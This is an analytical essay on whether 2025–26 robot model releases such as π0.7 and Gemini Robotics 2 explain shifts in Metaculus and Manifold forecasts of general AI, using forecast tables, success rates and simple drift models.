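In December, a trader asked why the price hadn't risen over the past year. The reply was "because timelines have extended in general". The forecast date on the general-AI question also moved later during the months when the market fell. Together, the comment and the timing suggest, but don't prove, that traders were adjusting to a broader change of mood about AI.

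Large standing offers may also have hidden small reactions. One trader offered 10,000 mana on YES at 46% in December, and another had offered 5,000 on NO at 55%. The price can't leave that range until one of the offers is filled or withdrawn. Similar offers in 2024 didn't stop the price from reaching 67%, so strong enough optimism can still push the price past them. Readings weeks or months apart can't show whether the price jumped on a release day and fell back.

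### The smaller robot questions

Metaculus has a question on when someone will develop a reliable, general household robot. In late October 2025, the median forecast was August 2032, with quartiles of 24 April 2029 and June 2038, from 53 forecasters. Interpolating between these dates gives about a 31% chance before 2030, while Manifold's traders gave 53% a month later. The two questions may have different resolution conditions, and the sites attract different people, but the gap of about 20 points is larger than the fall on Manifold over the whole year.

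Another Metaculus question is whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will be on sale for less than $20,000 before 2030. The forecast was 41.9% with 70 forecasters in mid-October 2025, and 45% with 71 and then 72 forecasters later that month. The newest of 71 forecasters has about 6.5% of the weight, so one new forecaster could have caused the rise. Forecasters thought a cheap robot that learns from video was more likely by 2030 than a reliable household robot. The two forecasts are consistent because a company could sell a robot that learns from video long before the robot can do chores dependably.

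Tesla's humanoid has attracted more interest. In October 2025, 161 Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of 23 May 2029 for when it would reach American consumers, with quartiles of 9 July 2027 and June 2033. This forecast appeared on the page of *Will Tesla Bots be available to US consumers* (2024), a closed question with a single forecaster. The same page showed an 18% chance that Tesla could mass-produce humanoids by the end of 2027. One reading of each forecast can't show whether a VLA changed it, and Tesla could start selling a robot that still does very little on its own.

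Metaculus also has two questions titled *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally*, about robots for domestic tasks before 2031. Both opened on 30 October 2024, the day before π0's release. The version that closed on 21 November 2024 had a median of 4.7 million, with quartiles of 1.6 million and 11.3 million, from 17 forecasters. The version that stays open until the end of 2029 had a median of 3.47 million from 23 forecasters in October 2025.

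The later number is a quarter lower than the earlier one, but the questions have different closing dates and may define a domestic humanoid or a sale differently, so comparing them would first require checking their full wording. Even if the wording is the same, 3.47 million is well inside the earlier quartiles, and a few new forecasters could account for the difference.

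## Forecasts and robot models in 2026

Between the end of October 2025 and the end of October 2026, Metaculus' median date for general AI moved from June 2033 to 8 November 2030, about two and a half years earlier. Robot developers released better models throughout that year, but most of the change in the forecast came in the last three months. By early December 2026, no robot had publicly built anything close to the model Ferrari.

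### π0.7 and training on imperfect recordings

Physical Intelligence's earlier models needed extra training on a difficult task before they could do it well. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin et al., April 2026) presents a model meant to do without that training.

Developers usually train a VLA only on good demonstrations because it copies whatever they show it. The π0.7 team also used clumsy demonstrations, failures and recordings of earlier models at work. Each training example came with a prompt that gave the task, the next small step, the length of the whole attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. When operators use the robot, they ask for the top score, no mistakes and a speed that only 15% of the recorded attempts beat.

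The team can also exaggerate the effect of these labels. For a draft movement *a*, the network estimates which change would make the movement more likely. It does this once with the full prompt C and once with a prompt C₀ that leaves out the labels, and then follows

$$\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid o, C) + \beta\left[\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid o, C) - \nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid o, C_0)\right]$$

where *o* is what the robot observes and β sets the strength. The π\*0.6 team had found that pushing this too far led to extreme, aggressive movements. Ai and colleagues kept β between 1.3 and 2.2.

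The prompt can also include pictures of what the robot's cameras should see a few seconds later. A separate image model with 14 billion parameters generates them from the current view and the next step, and replaces them about every four seconds. This matters for the model-assembly criterion because a kit's booklet also consists largely of pictures of the next stage. However, π0.7 needs pictures from its own cameras' viewpoint, so another model would have to convert each drawing in the booklet to that viewpoint.

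π0.7 has some memory, which π0.5 mostly lacked. It receives up to six earlier images from each camera, one second apart, so it can remember a part that its own arm has just hidden. The component that chooses the next step also receives a list of the steps chosen so far. Over a job lasting days, the robot would therefore have a record of what it had tried to do but not of what the inside of the engine looked like.

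Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with versions of the company's earlier models that had each been trained for a single task. Without task-specific training, π0.7 did about as well as the π\*0.6 specialists at making espresso, folding laundry and building cardboard boxes, and it completed more successful attempts per hour at the harder laundry task and at building boxes. When the team removed either the labels or the recordings of earlier models from the training data, performance fell on all of these tasks.

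The team also tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data, with instructions of three to six steps. It did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. In another test, it folded T-shirts with two heavy industrial arms, although its training data had no examples of those arms folding laundry. It matched expert human operators on their first attempts with the same arms.

For an entirely new task, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person talked the robot through each step. The team could then train the step-choosing component on that coaching so that the robot could do the task alone. A person reading the Ferrari booklet aloud would be giving similar help, and a judge would have to decide whether the robot was still working "autonomously".

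The company ran these tests itself, and Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their training data is so varied that they can't easily measure how new a test instruction is. Still, the results are better evidence of generality than π0's laundry videos, because one model did all the tasks.

### Gemini Robotics 2 and 2.5

Google DeepMind released two generations of its robot models in 2026. Parada (2026) announced the first on 30 July in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. The model controls a humanoid's whole body as well as its hands. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists the success rates the company published by task and type of hand. The table shows the rates most relevant to assembly.

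| Task | Hand | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | Five fingers | 92% |
| Precise insertion | Two-finger gripper | 89.6% |
| Collecting assorted tools into a set | Two-finger gripper | 78.9% |
| Picking up and placing objects | Two-finger gripper | 74.2% |
| Closing a bin bag | Five fingers | 44% |
| Closing a ziplock bag | Five fingers | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | Five fingers | 36% |

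The robot could unscrew a bulb far more often than it could screw one in, probably because screwing it in requires lining up the thread first. Google DeepMind wrote in a chart caption, quoted in eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*, that multi-finger manipulation "remains challenging". Even with an 89.6% success rate per insertion, a robot that doesn't correct its mistakes has only a one in three chance of completing ten insertions in a row.

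A second model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, plans the work and passes instructions to the VLA. It was tested on judging how complete a task was by choosing one of five bands, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and was right 57.4% of the time. Choosing a band at random would be right about 20% of the time. A robot following a long instruction booklet would need to track its progress much more accurately.

Parada (2026) announced a successor in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on 10 November. According to Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026), Google tested it on more than 200 tasks, and it succeeded 30% to 100% more often than the previous version and worked 20% to 30% faster. If the success gains are relative, a doubling would raise a 36% success rate only to 72%.

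The more important test took place on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2 humanoids took loose parts from bulk containers and arranged them on trays in the order each car required. They succeeded 96% of the time. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* describes the robots as having "assembled automotive components", but Infobae's more detailed account shows that they sorted parts so that human technicians could concentrate on the more complex assembly. The shorter version could easily mislead anyone checking the model-assembly criterion.

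If the 96% is the success rate per part, a robot would fill a tray of 20 parts without error only 44% of the time. In the earlier example of a 500-step kit, a robot that got 96% of steps right and repaired nine in ten of its mistakes would finish about 13% of the time. UA.News cites Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director, as saying the remaining 4% will be hard to eliminate, and Parada as saying developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and a wide range of tasks. Developers can aim for accuracy on one task to meet the model-assembly criterion, but the household questions require both accuracy and a wide range of tasks.

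### Human video and rented models

Several developers now use recordings of people to make up for the shortage of robot data. On 10 August, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2, which it said it had trained on more than a million hours of first-person video. That is roughly a hundred times as many hours as the robot demonstrations that π0's developer collected for that model. On 16 October, Nature Will (2026) claimed a similar amount for Natura-1, a 50-billion-parameter model for controlling robot hands. Its press release gives no success rates, so it offers little reason to change a forecast.

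Chinese laboratories also produced new robot models, including Alibaba's Qwen-VLA in May. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026), a September paper on a robot model, cites others such as RynnBrain 1.1 and HY-Embodied. Generalist, an American start-up, showed its GEN-1.5 model learning new tasks from a few examples. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* reviewed the year's demonstrations and recommended taking them with "a large grain of salt". It judged that robot AI still seemed very limited, though it might improve quickly.

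On 13 October, Physical Intelligence opened a waiting list for its latest models. Customers upload their own demonstrations, the company trains the model on them, and the model then controls the customer's robot over the internet (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Generalist opened a similar list the same day, and Google has had one for more than a year, according to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal*.

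This may matter more to forecasters than another video would. Outsiders with access can measure how often a model fails, and could try it on a Ferrari kit. Donald Hobson worried that nobody would bother to run a test with no commercial value, but that is less of a concern if a university group or a determined hobbyist can run it.

### What robots do outside demonstrations

The best independent check on these claims is a review from Epoch AI. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, rated robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation, using a five-step scale from "early research stage" to "production deployment". They published it on 10 February, before any of the releases above. These are some of their ratings:

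| Task | Rating | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Production deployment | Amazon's Vulcan works at close to human speed |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in lab | Figure's uncut one-hour video, about 95% accurate |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | π0.5 in unfamiliar homes, often not at the first try |
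| Connecting cables inside a computer | Significant limits in lab | Robots have only used ports that are easy to reach |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Significant limits in lab | No transfer to new locks or objects |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot does the whole job |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | A robot positions planks while a person drives the screws |

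Robots that handle objects commercially mostly do simple jobs in places designed around them. Dyna's earlier model folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of them passed the clients' quality checks. Household clothes vary more than towels, which are nearly identical. Figure's package-sorting robot was about four times slower than a worker, and Physical Intelligence's robot took about five times as long as a person to use a key. Rivière and Denain don't consider speed the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day.

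They give more weight to transfer, the ability to handle new objects and places with little new training. Of the six household tasks, only laundry and tidying had good evidence of transfer. Even there, nobody had shown that a robot could cope with an unfamiliar appliance or with a dishwasher that was nearly full instead of nearly empty.

π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 2 have since filled some of the gaps. In February, no robot had taken a bag out of an indoor bin or closed one. In April, π0.7 replaced the bag in a bin, and in July Google DeepMind's robot closed a bag in 44% of its attempts. π0.7's results in new kitchens and on a new pair of arms are also the kind of transfer evidence that Rivière and Denain found lacking. But none of the releases has demonstrated furniture assembly, and nothing about them suggests that its rating should be much higher now.

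Progress has still surprised some specialists. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist who had designed a "Robot Olympics" of difficult chores said he had "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected tasks such as using a key to need a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots managed without one after enough demonstrations. The robots succeeded about half the time across his tasks, according to Rivière and Denain. Forecasters who had also thought touch was essential would have had good reason to move their date for the kit earlier.

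Results in homes are much worse on average. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) cites a finding from Stanford University's AI Index that humanoids fail at about 88% of household tasks. That average depends heavily on which tasks and robots it includes, but it helps balance the impression given by videos that show a company's best work.

### How close is a robot to building the car?

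Assembling IKEA furniture is the task on Epoch AI's list most similar to building the Ferrari kit. It is harder in some ways, because Rivière and Denain require the robot to assemble a furniture model it hasn't trained on and to take no more than four times as long as a person. The Metaculus question has neither requirement. But a dressing table has far fewer parts than a 1:8 scale racing car, and they are larger. In the closest demonstration, the robot used no tools and handled only one type of plank, with purpose-built handles on the last one.

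The 2026 releases show many of the necessary skills separately. Robots can sort parts into the right order, fit a connector into a socket, fold a cardboard box and follow several instructions in a row. They are still poor at starting a screw with their fingers, and no one has shown them keeping track of a job with hundreds of different parts.

The rule that a single system must meet all four criteria also remains open. Google DeepMind uses separate models for reasoning and movement, but its *Gemini Robotics 2.5* presents them as "one powerful and versatile system", and the company would presumably describe them that way to a judge. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, tested such a combination by having language models supervise a VLA. The pair did worse than the VLA alone on tasks the VLA could already do, although the best language models closed most of the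 gap. The strongest language models helped on tasks the VLA couldn't do alone.

A model kit belongs in that second group, so a successful system may well be a pair. Anthropic's results make it somewhat more likely that a pair would work, but they don't show whether Metaculus would accept one.

A careful Metaculus administrator would want to see:

- a film of the whole build without cuts
- the instructions the robot received, and a statement of whether it had practised on the same kit
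- a record of every occasion on which a person touched the parts or restarted the robot
- the finished car, for someone outside the company to examine
- evidence that the same system also meets the exam, programming and conversation criteria.

The film could be very long. If a person needs 50 hours, as guessed earlier, a robot three to ten times slower would need 150 to 500 hours, or about one to four weeks at 20 hours a day. An edited film with a complete log might have to be enough.

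The question requires less than this list, since it doesn't rule out practice on the same kit or limit the number of failed attempts. Practicing on one kit until an attempt succeeds is probably the shortest route from current technology to meeting the criterion, and new services that train a model on customers' own demonstrations make it easier. If a developer claimed success without releasing video, the claim would be hard to believe while public robots still fail at light bulbs.

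### The general-AI median in 2026

These are the readings of the general-AI question, starting with the last one from 2025.

| Date of copy | Median | Change since previous copy | Robot releases in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 | – | – |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 2 months earlier | π\*0.6 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 7 months earlier | None of the main ones |
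| 31 March 2026 | August 2032 | 1 month earlier | None of the main ones |
| 21 April 2026 | June 2032 | 2 months earlier | π0.7 |
| 26 July 2026 | October 2032 | 4 months later | Qwen-VLA |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 | 23 months earlier | Gemini Robotics 2, DYNA-2, Natura-1 |

The seven-month move in March took only 17 days and didn't coincide with a major robot release, so the question's ordinary swings are larger than the four-month move in October 2025. The median date moved earlier by only two months around the release of π0.7, arguably the most impressive robot result of the year's first half, and had moved back by July.

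The copies also show that shortening the date range didn't cause the median's later drop to September 2032. On 26 February, the chart on the Metaculus question already ended in 2079, but the median was still April 2033. The lower median appears in the copy from 15 March. The earlier calculation that scaled up the old curve probably arrived at the same month by coincidence.

By 26 October, the median forecast on Metaculus was 8 November 2030, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036, from about 1,900 forecasters. A year earlier, the quartiles were 13 October 2028 and June 2045. The lower quartile moved only about six months earlier, while the upper quartile moved almost nine years. Forecasters seem to have become much more confident that general AI will arrive by the mid-2030s, though their estimates of how soon it could arrive seem to have changed little. The shorter chart may also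 have made it harder to draw long tails.

The move is larger after accounting for the passage of time. If nobody had changed their mind about the yearly chances, the drift formula applied to the October 2025 curve would have put the October 2026 median in early 2035. The crowd was between two and a half and a little over four years more optimistic than that, depending on how many people had updated.

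There is little evidence that robot models caused the 23-month move. It came after Gemini Robotics 2 and before Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced 15 days after the last reading. The July success rates would have given a forecaster little reason to expect the model-car task to be completed two years sooner. The weak-AI median had also moved earlier, to 3 September 2027, which suggests a wider change of mood among forecasters. Metaculus lists "key factors", events that users have proposed as likely to change the forecast. None of the eight shown on 15 March concerned robots, and the one with the most votes was a war between China and Taiwan.

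Even so, the new median implies at least a 50% chance that some system will meet the model-assembly requirement by November 2030. The October 2025 forecast implied at least about 37% by the same date. Some forecasters may have raised their estimate for robots, while others may already have expected a system to assemble the model car by 2030 and become more confident about the other requirements. The crowd now gives at least a 25% chance that a system will meet the assembly requirement by March 2028, about two years after Epoch AI rated furniture assembly as early research. That seems optimistic unless forecasters expect a developer to train a robot specifically for the test or have largely ignored the model car.

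### The LEGO and household-robot markets

A newer Manifold market, *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox a 5,000+ piece*, involves a task much like the kit. A two-legged humanoid must unpack a newly released LEGO set, read the manual and build the whole model in one continuous attempt, without help or programming specific to that set. A video from the robot's manufacturer is enough evidence.

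This is stricter than the model-assembly criterion in one important way, because a robot can't practise on a set that has never been on sale. LEGO needs no glue or screws, but 5,000 pieces leave many chances for error. If each piece is one step, a robot can make only about one uncorrected mistake per 7,200 steps to have an even chance of finishing. The market's creator also noted that most humanoids run for only about two hours before recharging.

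On 25 March 2026, the market's mean date was 24 June 2034. It gave a 45% chance by the end of 2028 and 57% by the end of 2029, so its median was around the middle of 2029. The 6% chance it gave to dates from 2050 to 2100 adds about three years to the mean. The market had only four traders, so these numbers reflect at most four people's opinions.

*Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* has far more traders, but its latest available price, 49%, is from 16 December 2025. If traders' estimate of the yearly chance of such a robot stayed at 15%, the price should have fallen to about 40% by mid-December 2026 because less time would remain. A price still at 49% would imply a yearly chance of 20%, meaning traders had become more optimistic. The latest readings of the Metaculus questions on the household robot, LEGO parity, the diaper-changing robot and the low-cost learning robot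 also date from 2025, so they can't show how forecasters reacted to π0.7 or the new Gemini models.

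## What else could have moved the forecasts

Language models have made far more news than robots since late 2022, and Metaculus forecasters follow both. A chatbot released around the same time as a VLA may explain a change in the forecast that looks like a response to the VLA. Forecasters may also have changed their minds about another part of the question, or new forecasters may have outweighed the earlier ones.

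### Language models in the same windows

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The general-AI median was 2040 in the autumn before ChatGPT and about 2033 ten days after GPT-4. Google also presented its robot model RT-1 in December 2022, but the readers who discussed the drop under *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* focused on the big AI companies. One wrote that a fire alarm had first gone off at DeepMind in 2017, or perhaps at OpenAI in 2020, and was now going off at Microsoft. Another expected an AI bubble to burst once people saw how deep learning struggles in fields without enormous datasets, which include robotics.

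ChatGPT came out too late to explain the start of the fall. The weak-AI median dropped six years around 12 April 2022. In the two weeks before, DeepMind published its language model Chinchilla, Google published PaLM and OpenAI showed the image generator DALL-E 2. DeepMind's Gato, the first of these systems that could move a robot arm, came a month later. The timing of the whole fall therefore fits language and image models, while the first VLA arrived after the fall.

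The timing is clearest for o3, which OpenAI announced on 20 December 2024. Two days later, the general-AI median was 1 January 2032. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, by the podcast host Wiblin (2026), puts it at July 2031 at the start of 2025. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of AGI questions across several sites, puts it around the middle of 2030 by 4 February. So roughly 18 of the 21 months of change happened more than two weeks before Figure released Helix, in a period with no major VLA release.

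There is also direct evidence that o3 affected forecasters. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey that was still open when OpenAI announced o3. Forecasts submitted after the announcement were generally more optimistic, for example about RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Late respondents may differ from early ones, but the questions were the same, so a change of wording can't explain the shift.

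The size of the o3 move is odd if forecasters had the model car in mind. The hypothetical forecaster gave the model-assembly criterion a 60% chance of being met by her median date and, if some system had met it, an 83% chance that one system would meet all the criteria. If o3 had made her certain about everything except the robot, her total would have risen from 50% to 60%, and on a logistic curve with s = 4 years her median would have moved about 19 months earlier. The crowd's median moved 21 months in response to o3, which had only shown better results at things like mathematics and programming. Either most forecasters didn't see the robot as the main obstacle, or they thought that better language models would speed up robotics research, or they weren't thinking about the robot at all.

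The median then moved the other way. Wiblin attributes the change in mood during 2025 to disappointment with reasoning models. People had hoped that training on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would also make the models better at messier work such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. More than two thirds of the improvement seems to have come from letting the models think for longer, and companies can't keep extending that time without many more chips. Wiblin also cites an estimate by the researcher Toby Ord that this training on checkable answers used computing power perhaps a millionth as efficiently as the older method of training on text.

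Wiblin's account doesn't mention robots, although the first disappointment bears on them. Someone who had concluded that skill at mathematics doesn't carry over to booking flights had less reason to expect it to carry over to working with screws and glue. Wiblin says he isn't very confident in his explanation, and its timing doesn't quite match the forecasts. He places the change of mood in the second half of 2025, but the median date on Metaculus had already become 27 months later between 22 February and 9 August. Some of that shift was probably the excitement over o3 wearing off.

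GPT-5 came out on 7 August, so it can explain only the change after that date, when the median slipped another 11 months by 30 October. It fits that change better than Gemini Robotics 1.5 does, because a better robot model in September should have brought the date forward. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) shows how one close observer reasoned at the time, using evidence that doesn't concern robots. It weighs the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, which had grown on or somewhat above trend, against signs that OpenAI expected little from training its models on more text.

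Wiblin recorded his episode on 29 January 2026, ten weeks after π\*0.6, and put the general-AI median at November 2033, five months later than at the end of October 2025. By 15 March it was September 2032, though no major VLA had come out in the meantime. Wiblin mentions that many people thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and the company's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, were starting to give models the independence they had lacked. If his figure was current when he recorded it, the 14-month move fits news about software agents much better than news about robots.

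### The gap between general AI and weak AI

The weak-AI question allows a further check, since none of its conditions involves a robot. An older copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, sets out its four tests. One system must:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short sentences in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to
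- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms in less than 100 hours of play.

Growing confidence in robots should narrow the gap between the two medians. The table shows this gap for every date when both medians are still available. For several dates, both medians come from a single page. These pages include Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* for autumn 2024, Anthony's (2020) question of the same title for October 2025, and the Longterm Wiki copy of 20 March 2026.

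| Date | Weak-AI median | General-AI median | Gap in years | Weak AI moved | General AI moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 | 14.7 | – | – |
| Probably April 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | 5.8 | 17 years earlier | 26 years earlier |
| Probably autumn 2024 | 21 October 2027 | 31 July 2032 | 4.8 | 21 months later | 9 months later |
| About 21 December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 1 January 2032 | 5.1 | 10 months earlier | 7 months earlier |
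| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 | 5.7 | 10 months later | 17 months later |
| 20 March 2026 | 11 April 2028 | August 2032 | 4.3 | 6 months later | 10 months earlier |
| 31 March 2026 | February 2028 | August 2032 | 4.5 | 2 months earlier | No change |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 | 4.2 | 6 months later | 2 months later |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 | 3.2 | 11 months earlier | 23 months earlier |

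The gap narrowed by about a year between spring 2023 and autumn 2024, a period that includes RT-2, Open X-Embodiment and OpenVLA. But both medians moved later, and the gap narrowed only because the weak-AI median moved further. The same thing happened between the end of March and late July 2026. Time alone can produce this narrowing, so it isn't a sign of confidence in robots. On 20 June 2026, the weak-AI question had a median of 23 June 2028 and quartiles of 11 November 2026 and March 2032 (Anthony). Because a quarter of the probability fell in the next five months, the median could slip by almost four months for each month without the event, according to the drift formula. For the general-AI question, the October 2025 quartiles give a slip of less than two months. The weak-AI median slipped one to two months in the five weeks to 26 July, well within the range the formula gives.

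In the winter of 2025–26, the two medians moved in opposite directions, which is the pattern a robot effect would produce. Between 30 October and 20 March, the weak-AI date moved six months later, which drift could explain, while the general-AI date moved ten months earlier. But if Wiblin's figure is right, all of the move toward earlier dates came after late January, not in the weeks after π\*0.6. Metaculus also edited the general-AI question, shortening its date range and making the exam slightly easier. Those edits could have brought its median earlier, and they did not affect the weak-AI question.

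From July to October 2026, both medians moved earlier, and the general-AI median moved a year further than the weak-AI median. At first sight this looks like extra confidence in robots. However, a nearby date has less room to move. Suppose forecasters decide that AI progress as a whole will be *k* times as fast as they had thought. The remaining waits for weak and general AI both shrink by that factor, and so does the gap G between them:

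$$W'_{\text{weak}} = \frac{W_{\text{weak}}}{k}, \qquad W'_{\text{general}} = \frac{W_{\text{general}}}{k}, \qquad G' = \frac{G}{k}$$

On 26 October, the median forecasts put weak AI about 0.85 years away and general AI about 4.0 years away. If the medians had stayed at their July dates, the waits would have been 1.8 and 6.0 years. The wait for weak AI had therefore shrunk by a factor of 2.1. The same speed-up would have cut the gap between the two from 4.2 years to about 2.0, but it fell only to 3.2. On this simple model, forecasters brought general AI forward by less than their new view of weak AI implied, which leaves no additional shift to attribute to robots.

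The model may be wrong, since faster progress in language models needn't speed up robots. The lower quartile in the October reading of weak AI is 23 September 2026, oddly a month before the date of the copy. The copy may be a little older than its date, or some forecasts may be stale. A careful forecaster might also put some probability in the past, since the resolution date can be earlier than the day the question is judged.

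Forecasts on two other questions with no robot requirement moved in the same direction. On Metaculus, the expected interval between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI fell from 42.2 months in the autumn 2024 copy to 32.8 in October 2025 and 28.1 in the October 2026 copy. Forecasters also raised their estimate of the best score any system would reach in 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, from 91.4 in March to 96.5. Forecasters had become more optimistic about AI in general.

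The gap between the weak-AI and general-AI forecasts would also narrow if forecasters grew more confident that AI would meet any of the general-AI criteria other than robotics. Some of the weak-AI tests are out of date, and a laboratory with a suitable system may see no reason to run it on Montezuma's Revenge, which could delay that question's resolution for reasons unrelated to capability. Two copies of the weak-AI question from October 2025 have medians five months apart, so a change of a few months in the gap means little.

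### The reasons forecasters give

The votes on Metaculus' "key factors" give some idea of what forecasters have in mind. In Longterm Wiki's 15 March 2026 copy of the general-AI question, a war between China and Taiwan had 84 votes, and strong regulation of AI companies by the American government had 52. Together they had almost three quarters of the votes shown. The other factors shown were a collapse in funding for AI companies (16 votes), AI agents reliably completing chains of more than 50 steps (10), a solution to aligning AI with human aims (8), American safety legislation (7), delays to power supply and limits on chip exports (7), and an AI that applies its training to unfamiliar situations "without crashing or failing" (1). Only the last could refer to robots, and it could equally refer to software.

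The votes are weak evidence of what forecasters find worth discussing. Users labelled the collapse in funding as something that would bring general AI earlier, so either the label is wrong or voters didn't look at it. On the weak-AI question in October 2025, one of the factors with the most votes was an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, which is presumably a joke. Votes also reflect how striking an idea is, which favors a war over a better gripper.

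The contrast with questions about robots is more informative. On Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, users listed two developments from April 2026 as bringing the date closer: Physical Intelligence's announcement of π0.7 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a reasoning model for robots. They also noted that computers have standard parts, which makes the task easier, and that it requires millimetre precision with several components at once, which makes it harder. The median forecast was 13 August 2030. The task resembles building the model car, but with fewer parts and no glue. In February, Epoch AI had found that robots could connect cables inside a computer only where the ports were easy to reach. The question has only 19 forecasters, but they had clearly noticed the VLAs.

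The forecast moved more on the question about a cheap robot that learns from video. It was 45% with 72 forecasters in late October 2025, and a later, undated copy of Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new* shows 74% with 112. The key factors listed there include progress on learning from video and shared collections of recorded movements, so robot learning probably played a part. But about half of them concern price and manufacturing, such as the cheap robots of the Chinese company Unitree, Chinese mass production and the many robots that already cost less than $20,000. The 40 newcomers could also have held as much as 90% of the weight in the later forecast. A VLA effect is most plausible on this question, but falling prices may account for much of the rise.

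The number of comments on the two AGI questions supports the same view. Between 20 March and 26 October 2026, a period that included the releases of π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 2, the weak-AI question gained 90 comments. The general-AI question, which requires a robot to assemble a model car, gained only 20. Forecasters who changed their minds about the model car would have needed to explain it on that page, and few people explained anything there.

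### Who forecasts, and what they have in mind

A few predictions could once move these forecasts by years. When one of the AGI questions had 298 forecasters, a commenter noted that its median had gone from 2043 to 2039 in a week with fewer than 18 new predictions. The general-AI question now has about 1,900 forecasters. It gained about one a day in the two months after o3, and then another 242 by 9 August 2025, about 1.4 a day. That spring, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own research, drew enormous attention, and Wiblin thinks it changed the mood. The 242 new forecasters could have had most of the weight in the August forecast, although some of the earlier forecasters certainly returned.

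Newcomers like these probably came because of a story about AGI. People who follow AI closely enough to join Metaculus are more likely than most to expect AGI soon, so a wave of them can move the median earlier without any news, and the median can move back when the wave passes. From December 2024 to October 2025, the general-AI question gained roughly 360 forecasters and the weak-AI question roughly 150, so some of the change in the gap may come from people who answered only one of the two AGI questions.

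Newcomers are also the people least likely to have read the conditions, and titles may have influenced them. The weak-AI question used to be titled "first Artificial General Intelligence system", without the word "weakly", so its early forecasters could easily have entered a date for AGI in the ordinary sense. *Forecasting AGI* does consider the general-AI conditions, and concludes that "robotic skills are probably the limiting factor". It gives its own date for AGI, between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 with a little over 50% confidence, on the grounds that an AGI needn't be able to control a robot. It also points to a Manifold question about AGI without a robot requirement, which stood at 47% for an arrival before 2028 when Metaculus had an even chance by mid-2030, and suspects that the different criteria might explain the gap. If so, at least some Metaculus forecasters were taking the robot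 into account.

If forecasters answered only from a general idea of AI, their forecasts should respond to language models and not to robots. The 21-month move after o3 is hard to reconcile with the opposite case, in which everyone treated the model car as the obstacle and responded only to robots. The crowd was most likely a mixture. The forecasters who read the question's conditions could then respond to a VLA without visibly moving the median, because newer forecasts from people who hadn't read the conditions would outweigh theirs.

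### The case for a robot effect, and the case against

The case that the robot models mattered is strongest over the full year to October 2026. In that year the weak-AI median moved six weeks earlier, while the general-AI median moved 31 months earlier. The change seems to have concerned the extra requirements of general AI, and the model car is the hardest of these by most accounts. The year's robot releases were better than those of any previous year, and π0.7 showed, in unfamiliar kitchens, some of the abilities that sceptics had said were missing. The forecasters on the computer-building question cited such releases as reasons for an earlier date.

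A year without weak AI should have pushed the weak-AI median later, but it hardly moved, so forecasters became much more optimistic about weak AI too. The expected wait for it fell from about two years to ten months, proportionally more than the wait for general AI, which fell from 7.6 years to four. Changes in the general-AI median also match robot releases poorly. By the time the first VLA came out, the median had already moved 25 years closer. It moved 18 months earlier between o3 and Helix, then later through the spring when Gemini Robotics and π0.5 came out. In 2026 it moved two months earlier around the release of π0.7 but had moved back by July. Its largest move that year followed Gemini Robotics 2, but the weak-AI median moved earlier in the same three months.

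The disagreement is about whether faster progress in language models brings a kit-building robot closer. Someone who thinks it does nothing for robots, and who trusts that forecasters read the question's conditions, must attribute much of the 23-month shift to robot progress. Someone who expects AI to speed up robotics research, as it speeds up programming, can explain the whole shift without any robot releases. The second view is easier to support because it also explains the jump after o3, when no new VLA had come out.
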